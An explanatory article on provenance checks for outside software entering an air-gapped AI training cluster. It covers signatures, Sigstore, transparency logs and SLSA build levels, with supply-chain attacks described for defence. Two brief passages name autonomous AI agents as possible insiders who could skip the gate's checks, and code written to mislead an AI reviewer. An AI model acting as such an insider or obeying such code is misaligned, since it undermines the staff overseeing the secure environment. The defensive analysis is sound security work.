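# Provenance checks on software entering a secure environment

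## What does a software gate decide, and whom must it stop?

A software gate is the point where an organisation admits, holds or rejects outside software bound for a secure environment. Provenance checks at the gate examine who published a file, which source code it came from, and which machine built it. Organisations that train advanced AI models need such a gate because they run large amounts of code written by strangers beside assets that foreign intelligence services want to steal.

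The example used throughout is a request from an engineer on a training team for release 2.4.1 of rowferry, an invented library that reads training data from storage and feeds it to a model in batches. The team's training cluster, a large group of machines working on one model, has no connection to the outside world, so someone has to decide whether to let the release in, and someone has to carry the file in if it is approved. Rowferry is written entirely in Python and contains no compiled machine code. It is therefore about the easiest case for a gate, but it still raises most of the difficulties.

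### From source code to the gate

Rowferry begins as source code, the text that programmers write and read. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that grades evidence about how software was made. It treats source, which people wrote or reviewed directly, as the start of the chain. The source sits in a repository, an online store that keeps every past version. Rowferry's maintainers are the people with the right to change that source or publish releases.

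A build turns source into the file that users install, and the build platform is the service or machine that runs it. In SLSA's model, a person or an automatic trigger asks the platform for a build and passes it settings, such as which version of the source to use. The platform's control software reads the settings, fetches what the build needs and starts a separate working environment. The project's instructions then run inside that environment and may download more tools before they produce anything. The platform's operator therefore controls the outer part of the build and the project controls the inner part, which distinguishes two of the attackers described below.

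For a pure-Python library, the build only bundles the text files into an archive and adds a description. SLSA still classifies a ZIP file of source code as a package rather than as source, because some process made it from something else, and a process that bundles files can also slip in an extra one.

The finished archive is an artifact, the file that people deliver and install. Rowferry's maintainers upload it to a registry, a public service that distributes packages. The main registry for Python is the Python Package Index, or PyPI. Rowferry also has dependencies, other packages that it needs to build or run, and those have dependencies of their own. SLSA rates each artifact separately from its dependencies, so the gate's staff cannot judge those packages from evidence about rowferry, even if that evidence is excellent. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft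 from the US standards agency NIST, cites the December 2022 attack on the machine-learning framework PyTorch, which worked through a malicious dependency named torchtriton.

Three cryptographic tools help the gate connect a file to this history. The first is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest whatever the file's size, and changing any byte of the file changes the digest. If the digest of the archive the gate received matches the one rowferry's maintainers published, the archive is, for all practical purposes, identical to theirs. The published digest has to reach the gate by a path the attacker does not control, because someone who can replace a file on a download server can usually replace the digest listed next to it.

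A digital signature deals with part of that problem. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature over the file's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature against the file, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as that it passed certain tests, written so that a program can check it. Provenance is the attestation that records which build platform made the artifact, from which source and with which settings.

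### A network with no outside connection

The cluster in the example follows a real design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company might build an environment that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. The label "SL5", for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that defined five levels by the strength of attacker a system can resist. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Level 5 is meant to resist the few attacks to which the most capable states give top priority. The draft standard puts such an attack at the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

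Nobody has built this yet. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not then possible, and current best practice at the leading AI companies still falls short of it, according to the SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force, the non-profit behind the standard, wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The design puts one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. It may cover several sites joined by encrypted lines. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the weights of protected models, including systems used for training. Each enclave stays within a single facility and runs only software that the organisation has tested, approved and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Elsewhere in the SL5 Network,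 researchers and AI models doing research may run code that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in confined machines with few privileges.

The same Rowferry file could therefore require two different decisions, depending on where it is used. In an experiment on a small model in the outer network, it might run in a confined machine after modest checks. As the data loader for the main training run, it would sit in an enclave next to the weights. The request in the example is for the enclave.

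The draft gives less guidance on judging such a request. It covers only measures that need years of preparation, and its supply-chain controls deal mainly with hardware and with screening incoming data. RAND addresses software more directly. Its benchmark for SL4, one level down, is that all software meets SLSA Level 3, which requires a hardened build platform. For SL5, it suggests taking software only from in-house developers or from an extremely reliable source. Read strictly, that excludes rowferry whatever evidence comes with it. But AI training depends on many layers of open-source software, and rewriting all of it in-house would be a huge job. An organisation that doesn't do so has to decide what evidence would make an outside library reliable enough, and provenance checks supply some of that evidence.

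### Admit, quarantine or refuse

While the decision is pending, the archive waits in a staging area, a separate system outside the secure environment, as the SL5 draft also requires for external data. The gate can admit, refuse or quarantine the release. If it admits the release, a copy goes inside and the engineer can install it. If it refuses, for instance because the digest differs from the one the maintainers published, the file never goes in. Quarantine is for unclear cases. Suppose that rowferry 2.4.0 came with provenance and 2.4.1 comes without it. The maintainers may have changed their build service, or somebody else may have uploaded the file, and a person has to find out which before the gate admits or refuses it.

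Admitting a malicious package can expose an organisation's credentials and files. On 24 March 2026, two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to many AI models, appeared on PyPI, according to *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), an analysis by the monitoring and security company Datadog. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the code ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, reports that the package has more than 95 million downloads a month and that the code took cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. Because the code ran on installation, staff who installed the package to inspect it would already have run the attacker's code. If their staging area held useful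 passwords and could reach the internet, the code would have stolen those passwords before the inspection began.

In the air-gapped cluster, malware of this kind could steal the same things but could not reach a server to send them to. Stealing the weights would require another route out, and the cap on outbound data makes that slow. The draft doesn't specify the cap, but at an illustrative one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to transfer. The cap is worth having because, as RAND points out, a thief with the weights needs little more than computing power and the model's architecture to use the model without restriction.

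The cap does not limit harm done inside the environment. A data loader handles every example that the model trains on, and a malicious one could drop some, alter others or add its own. Thiergart and colleagues say the assets that SL5 has to protect include inputs that could poison a model or plant a backdoor in it. Cruder sabotage can also do damage. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a single failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. A wrong refusal sets the engineer back some days, or delays a security fix, and the staff can reverse it as soon as they notice. A wrong admission may surface only after training has finished, and the staff may then have to train the model again.

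### Six attackers

Six kinds of attacker could get a harmful rowferry into the cluster, each from a different position. The real cases below come from SLSA's catalogue of supply-chain threats, except for LiteLLM.

- A *file swapper* controls part of the path between the registry and the gate and replaces the archive on the way. The operator of a mirror, a third-party copy of a registry, is well placed to do it: a researcher once ran mirrors of several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them.
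- A *credential thief* steals the password or access token that lets a maintainer publish, and uploads a file of their own as rowferry 2.4.1. An attacker used leaked credentials in this way to replace a download that users of the testing tool Codecov fetched directly.
- A *build hijacker* gets code to run inside rowferry's own build on an otherwise sound platform, for example by tampering with a tool that the build downloads.
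- A *platform attacker* controls the build platform itself, including its signing keys, and can change whatever it produces. At the software company SolarWinds, attackers planted a program on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build.
- A *malicious maintainer* has every right to change rowferry's source and puts the harm there. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, committed a change that redirected funds to themself.
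- An *insider at the gate* works for the organisation and can skip or overrule the checks, for example by copying an unexamined rowferry into the cluster and marking it as approved.

One group can hold several of these positions in turn. PyPI explains that the thief in the LiteLLM case got the publishing token through an exploited dependency, the security scanner Trivy. Datadog traces the same campaign from Trivy on 19 March, through packages on npm (the JavaScript registry) and another security tool, to LiteLLM five days later. Different positions can also look the same at the gate. When an attacker broke into the server that hosted the source of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes, the changes appeared in the official source, just as they would have if a maintainer had turned malicious.

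The insider differs from the other five because an insider can ignore the evidence about rowferry, however good it is. Many organisations therefore require a second person to approve sensitive actions. Guo and Tomlinson argue that autonomous AI agents have become insiders too, so an organisation that lets agents operate its gate has to count them among its possible attackers.

### Three questions about one file

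Given these attackers, the decision about rowferry depends on three separate questions. Is this the exact file that the registry offers as rowferry 2.4.1? Did the project's usual build platform produce it from the project's official repository? Is the source harmless?

All three depend on the engineer asking for the right library. One attacker in SLSA's catalogue uploaded a malicious package under a name close to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool. Such a lookalike can have matching bytes and an accurate build record, since its author really did publish it and build it from the stated source. Somebody at the gate has to compare the requested name and the repository address with what the engineer meant.

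The question about published bytes is meant to stop the file swapper. It does nothing against a credential thief, because the thief's file is the published one. PyPI delivered the malicious LiteLLM releases exactly as they had been published. A mismatch between the package and its source code exposed those releases, and the Mozilla.ai post bases its advice on that mismatch, which falls under the question about source and build. The build hijacker and the platform attacker can also undermine the answer to this question, since each tampers with the process that the gate's evidence describes.

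A malicious maintainer's package can correctly pass both checks. The registry serves what the maintainer published, and the package was built from the official source on the usual platform, but that source contains the malicious code. SLSA excludes this case from its scope, which covers neither code quality nor producers who intentionally make malicious software.

Provenance checks address the questions about bytes and about source and build. They also help answer the question about harmlessness, because a review of the source applies to the installed file only if that source produced the file. This link matters most for compiled software, whose machine code few people can read. It matters less for rowferry, because a reviewer could open the archive and read the text that will run.

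Reading code is still hard, and nobody can promise that a reviewer will catch a well-hidden flaw. If an AI model does the review, an attacker can write code meant to mislead the model. Thiergart and colleagues identify this risk and treat reliable detection of such content as an unsolved research problem.

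## What does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature on rowferry 2.4.1 proves that someone who controlled a particular private key signed exactly those bytes. On its own it does not show who that person was or when they signed. Signing systems add evidence of both, but most of these additions require the gate's staff to trust another party.

### One key, kept for years

In the traditional method, rowferry's maintainers generate one key pair and use it for every release. They keep the private key, preferably in a hardware device that computes signatures without revealing the key. The gate's staff obtain the public key once, through a channel they have good reason to trust, and add it to their trust root, the set of keys and certificates that a verifier accepts without further proof. When a release arrives, a program uses the public key to check the signature against the archive and returns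 "valid" or "invalid".

Checking a signature against a stored key is better than checking a published digest because staff need a trusted channel only once, to get the key, and not for every release. An attacker who can replace both the archive and the signature beside it still cannot make a signature that matches the stored key.

Linux distributions have signed their software for decades. McCann (2026) explains in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that Debian signs a file that leads to the hashes of its packages, while distributions that use the RPM format sign each package. The key belongs to the distribution, so a valid signature means that the distribution shipped the file. It does not directly prove anything about the programmer who wrote it.

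Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, and the verifier will report the signature as valid, just as it would for a genuine release. The maintainers can revoke the key once they discover the theft, but every verifier has to receive the revocation. An ordinary signature also has no reliable date. A thief who took the key in June can set a computer's clock back and sign a file dated March, so the staff need other evidence for every release the key ever signed, including those dated before June.

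Keys and passwords also tend to be stored near one another. According to GitHub, which hosts the source code of much open-source software, attackers who get into one package look for credentials that give access to others.

Projects can reduce the risk by requiring several keys. With The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, a project can require signatures from three of five keys, so a thief has to steal three. TUF also addresses old releases. If rowferry 2.2.0 had a security flaw, the maintainers' signature on it would stay valid after they fixed the flaw, and a file swapper could deliver 2.2.0 to someone who wants the latest version. TUF's signed records of the current version expire, so a verifier can detect that it has received an outdated record.

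### A key that lasts ten minutes

Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the long-lived key altogether. McCann dates npm's adoption of Sigstore-based attestations to 2023 and PyPI's to 2024. Suppose that rowferry's maintainers publish through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service. Signing then goes like this:

1. The signing program, running inside rowferry's release job, generates a new key pair in memory.
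2. The program asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short signed statement, in a format called OpenID Connect, that contains the repository, the branch or tag, and the workflow, which is the file that defines the job. When a person signs from their own computer, a login provider such as Google issues the token, and it contains an email address.
3. The program sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the matching private key. Fulcio checks that the token is genuine and current. It then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, and Fulcio enters it in a public log of certificates.
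4. The program signs the artifact's digest, or an attestation that contains the digest.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes to past entries. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The program discards the private key. It packs the signature, the certificate, the log entry with its proof and a trusted timestamp into one file, the bundle.

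The gate may receive the archive and the bundle months after the certificate has expired. The verifier therefore uses the timestamp to establish that the signature existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. In Rekor's original version, the log supplied the time. The redesigned version, which Sigstore released in October 2025, relies on a separate timestamp service. The verifier also recomputes the archive's digest, checks the signature against the key in the certificate, checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, and checks the proof from the log.

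A thief who recovers the private key a day later gains very little, since no honest timestamping service will give a new signature yesterday's timestamp. However, this arrangement adds several organisations between the maintainer and the gate, and an attacker can target any of them.

| Compromised party | What the attacker gains | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's account or release job | Valid signatures under the expected identity | A maintainer who notices a log entry they did not make |
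| Identity provider | Tokens for any identity the provider vouches for | The same, for each identity the attacker uses |
| Fulcio | Certificates for any identity | Someone who reads the log of certificates |
| Rekor | The power to show a victim entries that nobody else sees | Outside parties who compare versions of the log |

An attacker who controls only Rekor cannot sign as rowferry, because Rekor issues no certificates. But an attacker who combines control of Rekor with any of the other compromises can hide the evidence.

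### How a log proves that an entry is in it

Downloading a whole log to find one entry would be impractical, so logs arrange their entries in a hash tree. Suppose a log has eight entries and rowferry's is the sixth. The log uses SHA-256, and h1 to h8 are the hashes of the entries. It hashes neighbours together in pairs, so h56 is the hash of h5 and h6. It then hashes the results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, and hashes those two together to get the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

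The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint. To prove that rowferry's entry is under the root, Rekor supplies three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The verifier already has the entry and does the rest:

```
h6    = H(rowferry's entry)
h56   = H(h5, h6)
h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, an attacker would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody has ever found two. The real procedure also puts one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

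Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log with eight (2^3) entries, the proof has three hashes. For a log with 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, it has 30. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof takes 960 bytes.

### Two histories of one log

An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the operator has rewritten other parts of the log. A consistency proof lets anyone who kept an earlier checkpoint check this. Suppose a verifier saved the checkpoint when the log had six entries and the root was H(h1234, h56). The log now has eight entries, and Rekor supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier rebuilds the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new root from all three as H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). If both match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered the third entry, h1234 would be different, and no single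 value of h1234 could produce both roots.

A dishonest operator can get round this by keeping two logs. Suppose an attacker controls Rekor and has also obtained a certificate in rowferry's name. The attacker shows the gate a log that contains the forged release and shows everyone else a log that omits it. Entries are only ever added to each log, so its inclusion and consistency proofs succeed for the audience that sees it. Rowferry's maintainers, reading the public version, see nothing wrong. Engineers call this a split view. A gate is an easy target because its staff may see only the log data that arrives with the package.

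Witnesses make a split view much harder. A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest checkpoint it has seen and asks the log for a consistency proof before accepting and signing a newer one. An honest witness never signs two checkpoints that contradict each other. If a verifier requires signatures from seven of ten witnesses, an operator with two conflicting logs needs 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses must sign both, and the attacker has to corrupt those four as well as the log. Witnesses have little work to do because they don't need to read the entries.

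A gate cannot yet assume that a log's checkpoints are witnessed. Sigsum, a smaller signing log, includes witnesses in its basic design. Sigstore's redesigned Rekor runs on software that supports witness signatures, but these protect only verifiers configured to reject checkpoints without them. Most people who verify Sigstore signatures in 2026 probably still rely on Rekor's operators alone. The gate's staff can check whether a checkpoint carries witness signatures. They can also fetch Rekor's checkpoint over an unrelated internet connection and request a consistency proof between it and the one they already have.

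### A log that nobody reads

Witnesses guarantee that everyone sees the same log, including any forged entries in it. To find forgeries, programs called monitors read new entries and look for suspicious ones. If a credential thief signs a release from a maintainer's account, Rekor will contain a permanent public record of it, but that record protects nobody until the maintainer sees it and warns others.

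Transparency logs are spreading. McCann traces the idea to Certificate Transparency, which introduced public logs in 2013 to catch wrongly issued website certificates. The Go programming language has kept a log of package checksums since 2019, and its tools check downloads against that log. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported, Google extended a public log it had started for Pixel phones in 2021, so that users can check the Google apps on their Android devices against what Google meant to release. The Go log stops anyone from quietly replacing a published version, but it records packages published by attackers just as it records any others.

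Sigstore's developers maintain a free monitor that checks Rekor's consistency and searches new entries for chosen identities. The redesigned Rekor launched without the old version's built-in search by identity, so a separate monitor matters more than before. Someone has to run it, though, and for a library like rowferry that is probably a volunteer with little time. The gate's staff could run a monitor for every package they admit, but they would not know which entries the maintainers intended. At best, they could compare the log with the project's announced releases and ask about anything extra.

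A bundle is ready seconds after signing, but a maintainer may not read the alert until the next morning, so a gate that admits releases within the hour gets almost no benefit from monitoring. Holding rowferry 2.4.1 in the staging area for a week gives other people time to notice a problem, but also delays any security fix in the release.

### Whose signature is it?

Anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore signature. An attacker can log in under their own name, sign a malicious archive called rowferry 2.4.1, and receive a real certificate and Rekor entry. A verifier that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the archive. Staff therefore have to configure the verifier in advance to accept only signatures from the identity they expect.

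For rowferry, the expected identity includes the issuer of the token (GitHub), the repository, the workflow file, and the kind of branch or tag that the project releases from. The issuer matters because two login providers could vouch for the same email address, but one may check it much less carefully than the other. The staff have to establish these values once from the project's own documentation and history, not from the bundle being checked, which an attacker may have supplied. They then have to quarantine any later release whose bundle doesn't match.

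Provenance checks with loose settings can let malicious software through. In June 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages with valid provenance that named a throwaway branch. Proulx (2026) points out that npm's checks relied on the workflow's filename and accepted it from any branch, and that nobody checked which branch it was.

Pinning an identity also helps against dependency confusion. If the organisation keeps an internal package called trainutils on a private registry, an attacker can publish a public package with the same name and a higher version number, and an installer that searches both registries may choose the public one. McCann recounts that the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. A signature does not show which registry served a file, since a file signed once and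 uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. McCann proposes that every registry add its own signature, and that users fix in advance which registry may supply which names. The proposal assumes that attackers cannot get the registries' or publishers' private keys. A gate can get part of the benefit today by refusing any trainutils not signed by the organisation's own build service.

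Even a pinned identity only identifies an account or a job. In an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, the attacker took over the maintainer's logged-in session. According to a post on Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript development, signed provenance would have pointed to the right person, the maintainer. SLSA (2026) analysed an attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries in which the attacker took an identity token from the project's own release job.

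### When a name changes hands

npm spent more than a year checking the wrong part of an identity. Its trusted publishing feature, available to everyone since July 2025, lets maintainers publish without a stored password or token. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues an identity token, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes. As GitHub (2025) explained at the launch, npm also attaches signed evidence of the package's source and build environment unless the maintainer opts out.

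*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a flaw found by Bloom Security. npm recorded the repository by its name, such as "rowferry/rowferry". If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, somebody else could often register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename, and receive permission to publish. GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and included both numbers in its tokens, but npm did not check them.

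Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month, and carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. GitHub retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, but Bloom counted only names that an attacker could claim. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected a package only if nobody had yet published a version of it from the named repository. After a first successful release, npm tied the permission to the permanent number.

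Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced its fix on 2 October. A new publishing permission now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first use binds it to the repository's permanent identity. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

The attacker in this scheme doesn't need to steal a key or forge a signature, because npm attaches a valid attestation to the malicious release and the repository named in it really did produce the file. A gate that had pinned the old name would have accepted the release. Pinning the permanent number would have blocked it, and a verifier can check that number because Fulcio's certificates for GitHub jobs include it. However, the affected packages had never had a release from the named repository, so the staff would have had no earlier certificate to copy the number from. For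 a package's first release from any repository, they should look up that repository's owner and history before trusting it.

### How long will the algorithms hold?

All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. Most software signatures rely on elliptic curves, where the private key is a secret number d and the public key is the point on the curve reached by adding together d copies of a fixed starting point G. Computing the public key from d is quick, but recovering d from the public key on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps with the best published general method, which is far beyond any existing computer. On a 384-bit curve it takes about 2^192. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, which is why governments were already planning a move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist such attacks.

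In December 2026 that timetable began to look slow. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the move. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA told these operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software, but did not say that any of them is broken.

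Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was real. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The discovery is unrelated to the attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published days earlier. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

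Specialists disagree about whether the NSA's list of methods to look for means that some signature methods are broken. The list includes the signature scheme EdDSA and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. These include P-256 and Ed25519, two of the most common choices for signing software. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the same list would be expected with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so leaving an algorithm out doesn't mean the NSA considers it weak. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which reading is right.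 Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly.

Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he described as "the domain of national security". That is reasonable reassurance for most people, but it is much less comforting when the gate guards a frontier AI company's training cluster, because SL5 is meant to resist the most capable states.

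Sigstore would be exposed if Valsorda is right. Its short-lived keys use P-256 by default, as does the key that the original Rekor uses to sign entries and their times. The redesigned Rekor signs with Ed25519. Fulcio signs certificates with the stronger P-384, but that would not prevent a forgery. The certificate from rowferry's last genuine release is public, so an attacker who could break P-256 could recover the private key that the signing program discarded, sign a malicious file with it, and forge a Rekor entry dated within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The file would then pass verification, with the right identity and a valid bundle.

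The hash tree would remain secure, because it depends on SHA-256 and not on elliptic curves. Staff who saved a Rekor checkpoint before a break could still prove that an older release was in the log at that point. Saved digests of releases they have already examined would also remain reliable. Saving both now takes almost no effort.

Replacing the signatures will take longer. The main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA, which the NSA's guidance still recommends despite Anthropic's lattice results. An ML-DSA signature at the middle security level takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and a Sigstore bundle contains several signatures. In 2025 Sigstore's developers added ML-DSA to its data formats, initially for organisations that run their own copy of the service, and warned that it was experimental and not yet fully functional. It is unclear when the public service will switch,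 and staff should assume that a bundle depends on elliptic curves unless it specifies otherwise.

The official deadlines are several years away, but an organisation that builds a gate now will probably still be using it then. A US executive order from June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on the government's high-value systems by 2031. NIST treats RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size as deprecated after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). Hurst argues for systems that can change algorithms again without an outage, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats the same ability as part of the transition. The gate's verifier therefore needs a list of accepted algorithms that staff can change quickly, including by removing one overnight. Until post-quantum signatures arrive, staff can also require two signatures from different algorithm families on the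 most sensitive software, so that a forger would have to break both. One of them could use a 3,072-bit RSA key, which the NSA's guidance suggests may serve as a stopgap.

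## What does a build provenance record prove?

The build platform generates and signs the provenance record, so a valid record for rowferry proves only that the record came from that platform. The record's accuracy depends on how well the platform protects it from the projects that use the platform.

### The record for rowferry 2.4.1

PyPI's standard attestation covers only the publishing step. Suppose, then, that rowferry's maintainers also create a full provenance record in their release job, using GitHub's attestation tool. Here it is with shortened names and digests:

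```
subject
  name:          rowferry-2.4.1.tar.gz
  sha256:        5d0c...e91a
buildDefinition
  buildType:     GitHub Actions workflow
  externalParameters
    repository:  rowferry/rowferry
    ref:         refs/tags/v2.4.1
    workflow:    release.yml
  resolvedDependencies
    gitCommit:   8c41...07bf
runDetails
  builder id:    GitHub Actions, GitHub-hosted machine
  invocationId:  run 7120
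```

The *subject* is the artifact, identified by its digest. SLSA lets the project's own build steps supply this digest, even at the highest level. This does not open a hole, because any build can already copy a finished file from its input to its output. An attacker can therefore always get a genuine record that links rowferry's real archive to the attacker's repository, but gains nothing by it. To link a malicious archive to rowferry's repository, the attacker needs code running in rowferry's own build, or control of the platform.

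The *external parameters* are the settings that somebody outside the platform chose. Here they are the repository, the workflow file and the tag, a label that maintainers attach to a release's source code. Anyone who can start a build can choose these values, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires verifiers to check them. The platform's own settings go in a separate optional field, which verifiers don't have to check because they trust the platform. The *build type* defines how to interpret both kinds of settings.

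The *resolved dependencies* are the files that the build fetched, starting with the source. The record identifies the source by its commit, a saved state of the repository. Maintainers can move a tag to different code later, but a commit's identifier is a hash that depends on its contents. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, since SLSA requires only a best effort, even at Level 3. Rowferry's build also downloaded the tool that packed the archive, but the record omits it, so the record would be the same if a build hijacker had tampered with that tool.

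The *builder id* stands for everything that must be trusted to run the build correctly, including the hardware and the people who operate the service. A maintainer's home machine should have a different id from a machine that GitHub runs. Investigators can use the *invocation id* to find the logs.

### Checking the record

Before the first release arrives, the gate's staff prepare two lists. One contains the build platforms they trust, the identity that signs for each, and the highest SLSA level they will credit it with. The other contains the values they expect for rowferry. The verifier then follows SLSA's *Build* guidance for checking artifacts:

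1. It checks the signature on the record against the trust root, as for any other Sigstore bundle.
2. It recomputes the archive's digest and compares it with the subject. Without this step, an attacker could put the genuine record for 2.4.0 next to a malicious file.
3. It checks that the signed statement is a provenance record. A release job can also sign other statements about the same archive, such as a list of components, and those would pass the first two steps.
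4. It looks up the signer and the builder id as a pair. GitHub may sign for GitHub Actions, but a record with GitHub's signature and the id of Google's build service is worthless.
5. It compares the repository, build type, branch or tag, and workflow with the expected values. It also rejects any setting it doesn't recognise, because that setting might change the build.

The gate rejects an archive that fails either of the first two steps. It quarantines an archive that fails only the fifth step, since the maintainers may have renamed a workflow.

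Staff can also check the provenance of each dependency. They have to stop somewhere, because each compiler was built by an earlier one, and the chain eventually reaches a compiler with no provenance record.

The expected values can come from several places. In the Go language, a package's name is the address of its repository, so the name gives the expected source. Elsewhere, a project can publish the values, as long as someone who takes over one account cannot change them. The simplest method is for staff to check the first release against the project's documentation, accept it, and compare later releases with the first.

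Staff also have to decide how closely a new release's signing identity must match that of earlier releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared successive releases of 165 npm and PyPI packages that had at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Requiring the whole signing identity to stay the same raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages. Most of these alerts were useless, because the identity includes the tag, which changes with every release, for example from v2.4.0 to v2.4.1. Ignoring branches and tags cut the share to 13.9%, but would also let through a build from a throwaway branch, like the one in the June attack on Red Hat's packages.

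His compromise is to fix the repository and workflow, accept any tag, and still check the branch when a project releases from one. Under a rule that accepts any tag, 14.0% of the PyPI packages and 48.1% of the npm packages raised an alert. The PyPI rate is lower because most of those packages sign only from tags. This rule would suit rowferry, but anyone who can create a tag can attach it to unreviewed code, so the staff should also check that the commit belongs to the project's main line of development.

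### Valid provenance and expected provenance

Valid provenance is as easy to get as a valid signature. An attacker can copy rowferry's source into a new GitHub repository, add malicious code, build it there and offer the result as rowferry 2.4.1. The provenance record is accurate, but it names the attacker's repository. A gate that requires valid provenance admits the file unless it also requires the provenance to come from rowferry/rowferry.

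pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, shows how much this matters in practice. Since November 2025 it has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. It ranks the kinds of evidence but does not compare repositories. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone published malicious releases with stolen accounts or tokens, 41 releases in all, and ran pnpm's rule on them. The rule caught 17. He then worked out that the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence. In 13 cases, provenance from a repository of their own would have been enough.

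He also tested a rule that accepts only evidence from a repository already linked to the package. It refused the same 17 releases, and an attacker can't satisfy it with provenance from an unlinked repository. The other 24 malicious releases, including those of LiteLLM, belonged to packages that had no earlier evidence, so there was nothing to compare them with. These counts depend on the reconstruction, because the registries had deleted the malicious files and he had to infer some details.

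Missing provenance is a weaker warning than provenance from the wrong place. With pnpm's rule switched on, 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages failed to install, 14 of them because of version 6.3.1 of semver, a library for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published that release by hand to give users of an older version a security fix. Among 188 sampled packages with provenance or an attestation on a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without either. A gate that refused every such release would sometimes block a fix that engineers needed.

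### Three levels of trust

SLSA 1.2 grades builds from Level 1 to Level 3. Software that meets none of them is at Level 0.

| Build level | Requirement | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists, though it may lack a signature | Everyone who could have changed the file or the record, including the maintainers and the registry |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, then generates and signs the record | The platform, and everyone who can influence the project's build |
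| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from them | The platform and the people who run it |

Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a maintainer building a release from a private copy with unfinished changes, but an attacker can easily forge the record.

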